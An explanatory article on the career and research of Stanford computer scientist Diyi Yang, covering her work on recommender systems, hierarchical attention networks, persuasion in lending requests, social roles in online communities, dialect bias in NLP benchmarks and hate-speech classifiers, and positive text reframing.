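# Diyi Yang: career and research from Shanghai Jiao Tong University to Stanford's SALT lab

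## Who is Diyi Yang, and how did she come to study language and people?

Diyi Yang is an assistant professor of computer science at Stanford University, where she leads the Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab. She studies how people use language with one another and builds language systems that account for who is speaking, to whom and in what setting.

Her work draws on three fields. Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that builds systems to analyse or produce human language. Human-computer interaction (HCI) studies how people use computer systems and how to design systems for them. Computational social science uses large data sets and computational methods to study social behaviour. Yang showed why a computer scientist might want all three in her slides for a spring 2020 talk, *Language Understanding in Social Context*. She compared two requests for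 silence, one polite and one that begins with "Shut up!". Both tell the audience that a talk is about to start, but they differ in how the speaker treats the listeners, and a system that extracts only the information loses that difference.

On her own page at Stanford, Yang gives these dates for her career:

| Period | Institution | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2013 | Shanghai Jiao Tong University, ACM Honored Class | Undergraduate (B.S.) |
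| 2013–2019 | Carnegie Mellon University, Language Technologies Institute | Graduate student (Ph.D.) |
| August 2019 – August 2022 | Georgia Tech, School of Interactive Computing | Assistant professor |
| Since September 2022 | Stanford University, Computer Science Department | Assistant professor |

### Shanghai: the ACM Honored Class and a contest about whom people follow

The ACM Honored Class is a small elite programme for computer science undergraduates, named after the international student programming contest of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). According to a profile in the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily, *俞勇：坚守教学一线，培养“最聪明大脑”参与国际竞争* (2021), its founder, Professor Yong Yu, coached the university's team to the contest's world championship in 2002, a first for any Asian university. He immediately asked for an experimental class, and the university approved it within two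 days. In 2011, halfway through Yang's degree, the class became part of Zhiyuan College, where it trains the college's computer scientists.

At the finals, Yu had noticed that his own students hardly talked to each other, and then only about the contest problems, while students from other countries also discussed social and academic questions. He did not want to run a training camp for contests, so he made everyone take a two-year course in which students give talks on subjects outside computing and answer their classmates' questions. Each term they also assess themselves and at least five others in writing, with an example to support every comment. Yu forbids his students to take a job straight after the degree. Of the 392 people who had graduated by 2021, 84.9% went directly into a doctorate, so Yang's move to an American graduate school was normal for her class.

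As an undergraduate, she researched recommender systems, programs that predict what a user will like or choose, for the KDD Cup, a yearly data-mining competition. According to SIGKDD's *KDD Cup* (2012), the data that year came from Tencent Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service, and covered 10 million users, 50,000 items (people, organisations and groups that a user could follow) and more than 300 million records of recommendations. One of the two tasks was to predict whom a given user would follow. More than 900 teams competed across the two tasks.

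The team from the ACM class won the Weibo task. Its paper, *Combining Factorization Model and Additive Forest for Collaborative Followee Recommendation* (2012), has 13 authors, with Tianqi Chen first, Yang fourth and Yu last. The team combined two kinds of model. A factorization model assigns a short list of numbers to every user and every item, and multiplies the two lists to get a score for the pair. Training adjusts the numbers until the scores fit the choices people have already made. The model works well for stable tastes but badly for new users. An additive forest adds up many small decision trees, each of which sorts cases by yes-or-no conditions and adds a correction to the score. This makes it better at picking up patterns in when and how people use the service. With so many authors, outsiders can't tell which part was Yang's, but the paper shows that she worked on large-scale social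 data before she published anything on language.

### Pittsburgh: two advisers from two fields

Yang entered NLP at Carnegie Mellon. According to *Diyi Yang*, a 2021 Innovators Under 35 profile, she started there in 2013 as a master's student, but her own page lists only a doctorate there, from 2013 to 2019. She probably did the master's first and then the doctorate in the same institute.

Her first papers there were about massive open online courses, web courses whose students talk to each other in discussion forums. Her senior co-author was Carolyn Rosé, a professor of language technologies and human-computer interaction. In *Linguistic Reflections of Student Engagement in Massive Open Online Courses*, Wen, Yang and Rosé analysed the content of forum posts as evidence of how engaged students were. In *Towards an Integration of Text and Graph Clustering Methods* (2014), Yang, Wen and colleagues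 modelled the social structure that forms in forum threads, using both the text and the links between participants.

Robert Kraut, a social psychologist who works on online communities, co-wrote the next of these papers, *Exploring the Effect of Confusion in Discussion Forums* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2015), with Yang and Rosé. Eduard Hovy, an NLP researcher, was the senior author of a 2016 paper on document classification, discussed below. Both men were her advisers by 2017, according to Facebook Research's *Diyi Yang*.

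Yang has given two accounts of how her interests changed in these years. In the Stanford interview *Diyi Yang on language, computers, and societal impact*, she attributed the change to her move to Pittsburgh. English was not her first language, and dealing with differences in language and culture was a large part of settling there. She said this made her realise that "language is more than just words and grammar" and is closely tied to society and culture.

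The other account is about method. Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*, asked Yang what it is like to do research that intervenes in the world, and she answered that she had come to it slowly. In her early days as a student, she could not see the larger purpose of a project and looked for problems that would make a good test bed for her algorithms. Contact with HCI and social science taught her to begin with a problem that people actually have. Both accounts are recollections from years later, but the second fits her publications rather well, as the 2016 and 2019 papers below show.

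She held a Carnegie Mellon Presidential Fellowship in 2016 and a Facebook PhD Fellowship from 2017 to 2019. The research summary for the Facebook award has three parts. The first is the analysis of meaning, such as the structure of humour or the kinds of support that people offer each other. The second is the roles that members take on in a group, which became the subject of her dissertation. The third is intervention, for instance using recommender systems, which she had worked on as an undergraduate, to match members of an online community with suitable tasks or with people like themselves.

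In the summer of 2018, just after her thesis proposal, Yang went to Stanford as a visiting student with Dan Jurafsky, an NLP researcher on her thesis committee. Most doctoral students in her position took an internship at a company, but Yang told Potts that she wanted more time to discuss her thesis with Jurafsky and to get to know the Stanford NLP Group. She presented her work to the group and went to see Potts about implicature, the things a speaker conveys without stating them. The group's friendliness was one of her reasons for taking the job at Stanford four years later.

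### The hierarchical attention network

Yang's best-known paper from her student years, *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification* (2016), presents an algorithm for assigning labels to texts, such as star ratings to restaurant reviews. Older methods counted words and short word sequences, while many of the newer neural networks treated the whole text as one long string. The algorithm is based on the observations that words make up sentences, sentences make up documents, and some words and sentences matter more than others. Zichao Yang was the first author and Diyi Yang the second of six.

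The network works from the bottom up. Each word enters as a vector, here a list of 200 numbers that the network can adjust. A gated recurrent unit, a component that goes through a sequence item by item and keeps a running summary, passes over the sentence once forwards and once backwards. The two summaries at word *t* of sentence *i*, put end to end, form a new vector $h_{it}$ of 100 numbers, which represents the word in its context. Then comes the attention step:

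$$u_{it}=\tanh(W_w h_{it}+b_w)$$

$$\alpha_{it}=\frac{\exp(u_{it}^{\top}u_w)}{\sum_{t}\exp(u_{it}^{\top}u_w)}$$

$$s_i=\sum_{t}\alpha_{it}h_{it}$$

The first line transforms the word's vector using a learned matrix $W_w$ and offset $b_w$. In the second line, $u_w$ is a "context vector", also learned, which acts as a fixed query for informative words. Multiplying $u_{it}$ by $u_w$ gives the word a score, and the exponentials turn a sentence's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The third line multiplies each word vector by its weight and adds up the results to get the sentence vector, $s_i$.

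In an example with invented numbers, the three words of "food was delicious" score 1, 0 and 3. Their exponentials are about 2.72, 1 and 20.09, which sum to 23.80. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of 0.11, 0.04 and 0.84. One of the numbers in each word's vector measures praise, and its values for the three words are 0.1, 0 and 0.9. The plain average of these values is 0.33, but the weighted sum is 0.77 because "delicious" supplies nearly all of it.

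The network then repeats the procedure at the sentence level. A second recurrent unit processes the sentence vectors, a second context vector scores them, and their weighted sum is a single vector for the document. A last layer converts this vector into a probability for each label. Nobody has to mark which words or sentences are important, because the network learns the weights along with its other parameters, using only the label of the whole document.

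The team compared the network with published results on six data sets. The figures are percentages of documents labeled correctly. "Averaging" is a version of the network in which all words and all sentences count equally.

| Data set | Best earlier model | Averaging | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews 2013 | 65.1 | 67.0 | 68.2 |
| Yelp reviews 2014 | 67.1 | 69.3 | 70.5 |
| Yelp reviews 2015 | 67.6 | 69.9 | 71.0 |
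| IMDB film reviews | 45.3 | 47.8 | 49.4 |
| Yahoo Answers topics | 71.2 | 75.2 | 75.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 59.6 | 62.9 | 63.6 |

The gain over the best earlier model ranges from 3.1 to 4.6 points. (The paper's text gives the Amazon gain as 6.0, but the difference in its table is 4.0.) The middle column shows that the network without attention already beat every earlier model. Attention accounts for less than half of the gain on each data set, and on Yahoo Answers it added only 0.6 of the 4.6 points.

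Attention did let researchers see how much weight the network gave each word and sentence. Yang and colleagues plotted the weights of the word "good" and found them mostly low in one-star reviews and higher as the rating rose. This makes sense because an angry customer tends to write "not good" or to praise one dish out of five. In one five-star review, the network gave little weight to the writer's remark about not even liking scallops, which sounds like a complaint on its own but leads up to the statement that these scallops were amazing.

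By 2021 the paper had more than 3,600 citations, according to Innovators Under 35. Its technique is now outdated. From about 2018 the field moved to transformers, networks that use attention to connect all the words of a text to one another, instead of processing them one at a time as recurrent networks do. Developers first train transformers on huge amounts of general text, then adapt them to a particular task. BERT, which Google published in 2018, was the most influential early example, and by her 2020 talk Yang was using it in a system that rewrites biased sentences. Today's large language models (LLMs), very large transformers that can answer questions, write and converse, can usually rate a review when asked, with no special training for the task.

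### What makes people lend

In 2019, Yang, Chen and colleagues drew on the 2016 network to study which requests for money succeed. *Let's Make Your Request More Persuasive* used data from Kiva, a website where people lend small sums to borrowers around the world. Kiva lenders form teams and post messages urging their teammates to support a particular borrower. The study analyzed 41,666 of these messages and measured persuasiveness by the number of team members who then made the loan, on a logarithmic scale. Yang did the work as a student with support from the Facebook fellowship, and Jurafsky and Hovy were co-authors.

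The categories came from social psychology, mainly from Shelly Chaiken's theory that people judge a message either by weighing its arguments or by quick rules of thumb. The team settled on six strategies:

- **Scarcity:** the loan is about to expire.
- **Emotion:** the message describes a miserable or happy situation.
- **Commitment:** the writer has already lent.
- **Identity:** the borrower has something in common with the team.
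- **Concreteness:** the message gives facts and sums.
- **Impact:** the message explains what the loan will make possible.

Labelling every sentence by hand would have cost too much, so paid annotators labelled 1,200 messages, with only moderate agreement. The team then trained a hierarchical network with attention on both these labels and the number of loans for all the messages. Including the loan numbers helped. The best version put 56.9% of test sentences in the right category out of seven (the six strategies and "other"), compared with 51.8% for a simpler recurrent network that used only the hand labels.

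After identifying the strategies used throughout the collection, the team examined which were associated with success. Identity had the strongest positive association (a standardised coefficient of 0.087), followed by concreteness (0.041), emotion (0.030) and impact (0.024). Scarcity had a negative association (−0.076), which may seem surprising because shop websites use messages such as "only 2 left" to encourage sales. Yang and colleagues suggested that some loans had expired before teammates saw the message, or that teammates thought a small contribution could no longer save them. People may also write urgent messages mostly for loans that are already in trouble. In a second collection, 5,671 requests for a free pizza on the discussion site Reddit, scarcity was positively associated with success.

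These are small correlations. Adding all six strategies raised the share of variation the statistical model explained from 15.2% to 17.0%, and the strategy labels came from a classifier that was wrong on more than four in ten test sentences. The most reliable finding is probably that the results for identity, concreteness, emotion and impact were consistent across the two sites.

In her 2020 slides, Yang used the Kiva study to illustrate how she works. She takes the problem and the theory from social psychology and linguistics, uses NLP to make the theory measurable, and uses HCI to test the result with real users and try to change something for them. The Kiva study covers the first two steps, but it did not test whether rewriting requests would lead more people to lend.

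## What did her doctoral research find about social roles online?

Yang's dissertation, *Computational Social Roles*, addresses a problem in most online communities, where it is hard to see who does what. Members do different kinds of work, but nobody assigns it. Someone who greets every newcomer, for example, has no title and may never have thought of this as a job. A new member with an urgent question has no way to find the person best placed to answer it.

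In *Identify, Recommend, and Configure Social Roles in Online Communities* (2017), Yang wrote that researchers lacked a proper definition of a role and a systematic way to identify roles. She planned to work out members' roles from what they write and do, follow how these roles change, and build recommender systems that match people to roles and tasks.

*Seekers, Providers, Welcomers, and Storytellers* (Yang, Kraut and colleagues, 2019), the main paper of this period, defines a social role as "a set of interaction patterns regulated by explicit or implicit expectations" that people adopt in a social setting to reach particular goals. The four components of a role are therefore goal, interaction, expectation and context. A welcomer's goal, for example, is to help new members settle in. The interactions are encouraging replies to first posts, the context is the public forum, and the expectation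 might be that experienced members will be kind to beginners. Online expectations may be vague or absent, whereas those in an office come with the job title.

### The cancer support network

The team studied the Cancer Survivor Network, which the American Cancer Society runs for patients and their carers. According to earlier research that the paper cites, one in ten requests for support in such communities gets no reply, and many replies offer sympathy to someone who wanted information. The data covered December 2003 to March 2018 and included 66,246 registered users, 141,122 discussion threads, 1,080,260 comments and 139,807 private messages.

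Four nursing students rated a sample of 1,000 opening messages and their first replies for nine "conversational acts": seeking and giving information, seeking and giving emotional support, empathy, encouragement, appreciation, and positive and negative talk about oneself. The students agreed well (an average of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). The team trained models to imitate the ratings, and the models' scores correlated with the students' at 0.71 on average. The models then rated every message on the site. The students could not read private messages for privacy reasons, so the team used the models trained on forum messages for those too, and warned that they might be less accurate there.

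The nine acts were among 83 features. Others measured words about anxiety, family or religion, topics such as chemotherapy side effects, the number of links a person posted, and how often that person talked to newcomers. Only two features represented expectations: messages exchanged with moderators, and words like "should" and "must". The team calculated all the features for each of about 517,000 sessions, defining a session as a stretch of activity without a 24-hour break.

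### From sessions to roles

To group the sessions, the team used a Gaussian mixture model. It treats each session as a point whose coordinates are the 83 measurements, and the whole collection as several overlapping clouds of points, one for each role:

$$p(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(x\mid\mu_k,\Sigma_k),\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k=1$$

Here $p(x)$ is how common sessions like $x$ should be, and $K$ is the number of roles. For role $k$, $\mu_k$ is the centre of the cloud, $\Sigma_k$ is its shape, and $\pi_k$ is its share of all sessions. $\mathcal{N}$ is a bell curve in many dimensions, high near the centre and low far from it. Training adjusts the centres, shapes and shares until the formula fits the sessions, so nobody has to supply the roles in advance. A role's share in one session is its term in the sum divided by the whole sum.

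Ruth, an invented member who has just had a diagnosis, asks in her first session what her test results mean and describes her week. This simplified example uses only two measurements, and Ruth scores 2.0 standard deviations above average for seeking information and 1.0 above average for talking about herself. It also uses only three roles, each with a round cloud. The frequencies below are real, but the centres are invented. "Closeness" is the height of the bell curve at Ruth's point, $e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is her distance from the centre.

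| Role | Centre | Closeness | Frequency | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informational support seeker | (1.7, 0.5) | 0.844 | 0.089 | 0.0751 | 61% |
| Story sharer | (0.7, 1.5) | 0.379 | 0.102 | 0.0387 | 32% |
| Emotional support provider | (−0.5, 0) | 0.0266 | 0.333 | 0.0089 | 7% |

The model gives Ruth's session a 61% share for information seeker and 32% for story sharer. A Gaussian mixture model assumes that each session belongs to a single cluster, and the shares express uncertainty about which one. Yang and colleagues instead interpret them as a mixture of roles that a person holds at once. Ruth's shares could mean that she both seeks information and shares stories, or that her session is hard to classify.

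The researchers had to choose the number of roles themselves. They tried every number from 2 to 20 and compared the results using the Bayesian Information Criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. Any number from 10 to 15 seemed to work. They then showed the strongest features and three most typical members of each role to five of the site's moderators and a senior researcher, and settled on 11 roles.

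The last column of the next table gives the change in the rate at which members left the site when their share in a role was one standard deviation higher.

| Role | % of sessions | Typical behaviour | Rate of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support provider | 33.3 | Comforts others across several forums | No clear difference |
| Welcomer | 15.9 | Replies to newcomers with encouragement | −12% |
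| Informational support provider | 13.3 | Gives advice on symptoms and drugs | No clear difference |
| Story sharer | 10.2 | Describes own experiences at length | −13% |
| Informational support seeker | 8.9 | Starts threads with questions | +32% |
| Private support provider | 5.3 | Supports others in private chats | −16% |
| Private communicator | 5.3 | Uses only private chats | No clear difference |
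| All-round expert | 2.5 | Active in public and in private | −13% |
| Newcomer member | 2.4 | Asks for help soon after joining | +5% |
| Knowledge promoter | 2.2 | Posts links to outside sources | +9% |
| Private networker | 0.8 | Chats privately with many members | −8% |

The six experts agreed on the name and character of every role except the all-round expert. They also thought the list was comprehensive, except that it left out members who act as police, complaining to moderators about rule-breakers and telling people off. One expert said these members "stick in your memories", though there aren't many of them.

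The model did not find a police officer role, but it had little chance of picking up someone who enforces norms, because only two of its 83 features covered expectations. The team measured seeking, giving and self-disclosure in detail, and the model found seekers, providers and story sharers. The team also split many features into public and private versions, and the model found several private roles. So the choice of features largely determined what kind of role could appear, though which behaviours went together, and how often, still depended on the data. The common roles stayed much the same when the team grouped activity by calendar day. The team did not ask members whether they recognised themselves in these roles, and lists this among the study's limitations.

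### How members changed, and who stayed

In their first month, roughly 20% of members were seeking information and 15% were sharing their stories. Both roles became less common the longer people stayed, and supporting others became more common. The comparison covers only people who used the network for at least a year, so the change does not simply reflect seekers dropping out. Interviews with 12 users were consistent with this change. One had stayed at first for the information but later found it more helpful to talk with people who had been through similar things.

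The paper also calculates how often members moved from one role to another between sessions, counting only the largest role in each. Information seekers became emotional support providers in the next session 32.6% of the time, which the team took as a sign of reciprocity, with people who receive help eventually giving it back. But the figure was 33.5% for welcomers, 31.2% for story sharers and 33.6% for people who were already providing emotional support, and emotional support provider is the largest role in a third of all sessions. Seekers therefore seem to soon behave like everyone else, so the 32.6% figure is rather weak evidence that asking for help leads to giving it.

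The team studied the rate of leaving with survival analysis, a statistical method for studying the time until an event, and controlled for gender, months on the site and whether the member had cancer. Information seekers were the most likely to leave. Among first-time users, 64.2% of story sharers came back for a second session, compared with 35.5% of those in all other roles. The paper's discussion says that support providers stayed longer, but its table shows this only for those who gave support privately. The paper also marks the result for newcomers as significant at the 0.001 level, but the standard error it reports implies a weaker p-value of about 0.03.

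None of this shows that a role makes people stay. Helping others may attach people to the community, or those who already plan to stay may be the ones who start helping. Yang and colleagues say they cannot tell which. Leaving isn't always a failure either, since someone like Ruth may get a good answer and have no reason to return.

The overall mix of roles on the site was fairly stable over 13 years, except that informational support providers rose from 11–13% in earlier years to 25.5% in 2017, and welcomers fell to 4% in recent years. The team wondered whether long-standing members had become less welcoming.

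### Wikipedia editors

Yang had already looked for roles on Wikipedia, where members write articles together and researchers can test whether the mix of roles improves them. Earlier studies mostly counted edits by area of the site, which can't distinguish someone who fixes commas from someone who writes new paragraphs. Yang, Halfaker and colleagues therefore defined 24 types of edit in *Who Did What* (2016). Most combine an action (insert, delete or modify) with an object, such as information, a reference or a link. They labelled about 2,000 edits by hand and trained a classifier on them. The classifier found 57.5% of the labels that people had assigned, and 73% of the labels it gave were correct.

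The team applied the classifier to 626,761 revisions by 38,520 registered editors, all from December 2014. It then used a model based on latent Dirichlet allocation, which finds topics in documents from words that tend to occur together. The team treated editors as documents and types of edit as words, so the "topics" were roles. Unlike a Gaussian mixture, the model allows one editor's work to come from several roles. The team also counted edits to discussion and policy pages, reversals of other people's changes, and probable vandalism.

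The research identified eight roles among Wikipedia editors. Substantive experts add text and references, copy editors correct and rephrase, and vandal fighters undo damage. "Wiki gnomes", a term from Wikipedia, make small repairs to links and formatting. Fact updaters maintain information such as the boxes of key facts beside articles, while fact checkers mostly delete content. Social networkers spend their time on discussion and profile pages, and "Wikipedians" organise the site behind the scenes.

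Editors' mixes of roles explained 56% of the variation in how many edits of each type they made. The eight roles came from these same counts, so the figure measures how well the roles summarise the data, not how well they predict new behaviour. The share explained also varied widely by type of edit. It was 81% for grammar edits but less than 9% for paraphrasing, although paraphrasing is one of the three behaviours that define a copy editor.

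The Signpost's *Recent research* (2016), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, welcomed the idea that editors mix several roles but found some of the role names odd. One role was called "Wikipedian", and changing references counted as typical of social networkers. The reviewer called the step from patterns in data to words "often a weak link". The name "Fact checker" seems open to the same objection, since the data show only that these editors remove a lot of material.

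The team tested whether roles mattered for quality by tracking 151,452 articles through the first half of 2015 and scoring them automatically from 0 to 5. Articles improved more when substantive experts did a larger share of the editing, but this advantage shrank as an article's starting quality rose. The pattern was reversed for wiki gnomes. This makes sense because short articles need more content before they need tidying.

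The effects are tiny, however. Starting quality and the amount of editing explained 21.9% of the variation in improvement, and adding the roles raised this to 22.8% at most. The automatic score also depends partly on an article's length and number of references, both of which substantive experts add to. The team noted that the gnomes may be drawn to articles that other people are making worse.

The edit types describe what an editor changed but not why. In *Identifying Semantic Edit Intentions from Revisions in Wikipedia*, Yang, Halfaker and colleagues (2017) introduced 13 categories of intention, which they developed with Wikipedia editors.

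### A recommender for patients

Yang's plan to match people with one another led to a working system on the Cancer Survivor Network. The system suggests threads using matrix factorization, the technique she had worked with as an undergraduate. In *Language in Social Context*, a set of slides from her time at Georgia Tech, Yang reports that more than 11,000 people had signed up for the system since 2018.

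An early test, with results up to May 2018, compared three ways of suggesting threads to members. Members opened 2.23% of the suggestions when these were recent threads from their favourite forum. Suggestions from the same forum based on the member's history did no better, at 1.97%. History-based suggestions from the whole site reached 3.60%, a gain of 61% over the recent threads. Personalisation therefore helped only when the suggestions could come from outside the favourite forum. The test had no group that saw threads from other forums without personalisation, so some of the gain may come from variety. It also did not test recommendations based on roles, which were still being developed.

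Yang told Potts that putting her "fancy algorithm" on a real website gave her a much bigger problem than she was used to. Besides accuracy and click-through rates, she had to think about speed, memory, cost, fairness and what to show new users, about whom the system has almost no data. She thinks a three-point improvement on a test set means little until someone works out what it changes for the system's users. She also asked who should judge whether a system works.

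In their 2019 paper, Yang and colleagues discuss the risk that role-based recommendations could become self-fulfilling. If a site classifies a member as an information seeker and keeps showing her threads that suit seekers, she may never try welcoming anyone. They wanted researchers to interview members and compare their behaviour with a baseline as this work moved from describing roles to acting on them.

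## What did she build at Georgia Tech, and what do her awards recognise?

Yang set up the SALT Lab after she joined Georgia Tech in 2019 and took it with her to Stanford. Stanford now lists Caleb Ziems, the first author of two of the lab's main Georgia Tech papers, among her doctoral advisees.

According to Georgia Tech's *Assistant Professor Named 2021 Microsoft Research Faculty Fellow* (2021), Yang wrote in a funding proposal that NLP was good enough for products such as personal assistants, but that "current NLP systems largely ignore the social part of language". The lab set out to address this omission, and its early projects dealt with biased writing, mental health problems and online support groups such as the cancer network.

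The lab had six papers at the July 2022 meeting of NAACL, a leading NLP conference, according to Georgia Tech's *Latest NLP Research Derives Insight from Growing Volume of Digital Text* (2022). Only one had an obviously social subject, explaining why a text is toxic. Two were about robustness, or how well a model performs on input unlike its training data, and three were about helping models handle new combinations of familiar phrases.

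### The social factors that systems miss

Yang and Dirk Hovy of Bocconi University (not Eduard Hovy, her former adviser) set out the theory behind the lab's programme in *The Importance of Modeling Social Factors of Language* (2021). They argued that NLP had focused on the information in a text and neglected seven social factors: the speaker, the receiver, the relation between them, the context, social norms, culture and ideology, and the goal of the communication.

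For example, an outsider may use a slur as an attack, while members of the group may use the same word among themselves as a friendly form of address. A classifier given only the text has to treat both cases alike, so it will get one wrong.

The paper takes a position and organises a problem, but it does not measure how much each factor matters. Three years later, in *The Call for Socially Aware Language Technologies*, Yang, Hovy and colleagues (2024) still saw only limited progress.

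### VALUE: rewriting a test in African American English

Social media platforms use automatic classifiers to remove hateful posts. Yang told Potts that while working on such classifiers, her group noticed a strong bias against dialect, with harmless posts being labelled abusive. For *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), other researchers had trained classifiers on five collections of tweets, and every classifier assigned labels such as "hate speech" more often to African American English (AAE) than to standard American English. Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021), a team that included Yang, reduced this bias by adding a classifier that specialised in AAE, with little loss of overall performance.

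One of Yang's students, who speaks AAE herself, pushed for more work of this kind, and the lab began to ask whether dialect also causes trouble in ordinary language tasks. Nearly 33 million people speak AAE, but GLUE, a standard benchmark at the time, contained only standard English. In *VALUE*, Ziems, Chen and colleagues (2022) rewrote GLUE's sentences in AAE and kept the correct answers. If the meaning is the same, a model that understands both dialects should score equally well on both versions.

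The team found AAE speakers through DataWorks, a Georgia Tech initiative that trains and employs people from poorer and under-represented Atlanta communities to work on data. Yang told Potts that six people took part in design sessions, while the paper credits four volunteers with helping to design the checks. These sessions changed the researchers' questions. Linguists call a sentence "acceptable" if it follows a speaker's grammar, but the word reminded participants of people who had dismissed their English as improper. The team asked instead whether the words and their order "make sense". Participants also disagreed more about what sounds natural in company than about grammar, so they helped write a separate ten-point scale that runs from "not very cool" to "cool".

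The rewriting program has rules for 11 features of AAE, which the team took from linguists' field research. One sentence shows how they work:

- **Before:** He doesn't have a camera.
- **After:** He don't have no camera.

The program first labels each word's part of speech and works out which words depend on which. It finds a negated verb, "have", whose object is "a camera". The rule for double negatives applies only to indefinite objects, so it changes "a camera" to "no camera" but would leave "the camera" alone. Another rule removes the special verb ending for "he" and "she", which turns "doesn't" into "don't". Other rules drop "are" from "We are better than before" or the possessive from "Rolanda's bed".

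Vocabulary needed a different method because the team knew of no full dictionary of AAE. It used tweets to train a vector for each word, with similar vectors for words that occur in similar surroundings. From a set $S$ of known word pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, one from each dialect, it then calculated the average difference:

$$c=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in S}(x_i-y_i)$$

The result, $c$, is roughly the direction that leads from one dialect to the other. The team searched for other word pairs whose difference pointed the same way and found 2,460 candidates. They removed mismatches such as "mom" and "gramps" by hand and kept 1,988 pairs, including "sister" and "sista".

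Three DataWorks workers then checked the grammar in each of 2,556 rewritten sentences. By majority vote they accepted between 91% and 98% of the changes, depending on the rule. Unanimous approval ranged from 58% for "it's" meaning "there is" to 85% for the dropped possessive. The standard measure of agreement was only 0.26 (1 is perfect), though this measure can be low when almost every answer is yes. The rule for grammatical uses of "ass" went unchecked because the workers found the subject sensitive.

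### How much accuracy did the models lose?

The team tested RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on five of the seven tasks. The first two columns of figures show results for the model when trained only on standard English.

| Task | Standard English | AAE | AAE, after training on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this film review positive? | 94.6 | 92.4 | 93.9 |
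| Does this sentence answer the question? | 92.8 | 91.4 | 92.3 |
| Do these two questions mean the same? | 90.9 | 89.5 | 90.1 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 83.6 | 82.8 | 83.6 |
| The same, with a small data set | 66.4 | 67.8 | 69.1 |

The model scored 0.7 to 2.2 points lower in AAE on six of the seven tasks. The exception is the task in the last row, which has a small data set and less stable scores. Yang described the result to Potts as a "strong disparity", which seems too strong for these figures, but small differences matter more when a model is nearly always right. On film reviews, for example, its error rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, which is about 40% more mistakes. Training on both dialects narrowed the gap but did not close it.

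Changing only the grammar, without adding slang, accounted for 1.4 of the 2.2 points the model lost on film reviews. In the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the team also introduced features one at a time and counted how often a correct answer became wrong. This happened in 6.9% of cases with double negatives, 5.9% with new vocabulary and 2.9% with changed verb endings. In one example, the model treated "not see no resemblance" as if the two negatives cancelled out. The team describes another construction, as in "don't nothing last forever", as the most difficult, at 9.1%, but that figure comes from one error in 11 cases.

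Yang regards VALUE as a stress test rather than a faithful sample of AAE. The program inserts as many features as it can, while real speakers use more or fewer depending on who they are with. Participants found some sentences awkward. They recognised certain patterns only from their grandparents, or expected people in Chicago or Los Angeles to phrase things differently. The checks involved only speakers from Atlanta, and the rules cover grammar and vocabulary but not implied meaning. RoBERTa is also tiny by today's standards, so the figures don't show how well a current LLM handles AAE.

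*Multi-VALUE* (2022), the lab's successor to VALUE, has 189 rules and covers 50 English dialects. It tests question answering, translation and semantic parsing, which turns a sentence into a formal command a computer can run.

### Back to hate speech

The lab then returned to its original problem. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, trained two classifiers on different collections of labelled tweets and applied them to 50,000 tweets that were very probably in AAE. They also replaced swear words in about 6,000 tweets with milder ones, such as "butt" for "ass", and classified those tweets again. Twitter had already moderated the tweets, so few can have been real hate speech.

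| Classifier and label | Original tweets (%) | Swear words replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier: offensive | 96.2 | 64.1 |
| First classifier: hate | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Second classifier: abusive | 67.8 | 51.0 |
| Second classifier: hate | 27.9 | 5.5 |

Yang told Potts that removing certain words reduced the disparity for hate speech but not for abusive or offensive language. The published figures don't quite support this. In the second classifier, hate labels fell by four fifths, but abusive labels also fell, by a quarter. In the first, offensive labels fell by a larger proportion than hate labels. Each tweet gets only one label, so any tweet that moves from "hate" to "abusive" offsets some of the fall in abusive labels. The study also had no matching tweets in standard English, so it could not measure the disparity between dialects.

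Grammar seemed to make little difference. Tweets with AAE features such as "finna" (about to) received much the same labels as the rest. But the search used a list of fixed words and phrases, and it found only 138 tweets in the category that includes double negatives.

The replacement of swear words was also imperfect. In a manual check of 50 tweets, 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Bose, Pandey and Fund repeated this part of the study in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* and broadly confirmed that swear words affect the labels, but the size of the effect depended on how they chose the replacements.

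### Positive reframing

In another project, *Inducing Positive Perspectives with Text Reframing*, Ziems, Li and colleagues (2022) tried to help people see their own situation differently. They wanted a system that would find a positive angle without contradicting the writer. Earlier systems could turn "this was a bland dish" into "this was a tasty dish", which reverses the meaning. Theirs would instead write something like "I've made dishes that are much tastier than this one."

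The team took six strategies from psychology. A writer can treat a problem as a chance to grow, remember that it will pass, replace harsh words with neutral ones, look at the good side, recall personal strengths or values, or express gratitude. The team paid 204 online workers to rewrite tweets with the hashtag #stressed and record which strategies they used, producing 8,349 pairs of original and rewritten text. Looking at the good side was the most common strategy, used in 49% of the rewrites.

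The team trained several models on these pairs. BART, a transformer that turns one text into another, performed best. The team gave GPT-3, an early LLM, only five examples. Three people then rated 50 texts on scales from 1 to 5.

| Writer | Keeps the meaning | Positive | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, told which strategies to use | 4.23 | 4.07 | 4.27 |
| GPT-3, shown five examples | 3.73 | 4.17 | 4.27 |
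| Human workers | 3.80 | 3.82 | 4.18 |

Ziems and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 failed to preserve meaning and that training on their data was probably more reliable. But the human rewrites scored only 0.07 higher than GPT-3 for meaning, and BART outscored both. These scores may reflect how meaning was rated more than how well people wrote, because a system can score well for meaning by changing very little. The team examined 100 of BART's outputs more closely and found that 26% made only insubstantial changes, 9% contradicted the original and 6% contradicted themselves. One tweet said that a maths class was impossible to pass, and BART's version said "I know I can pass it".

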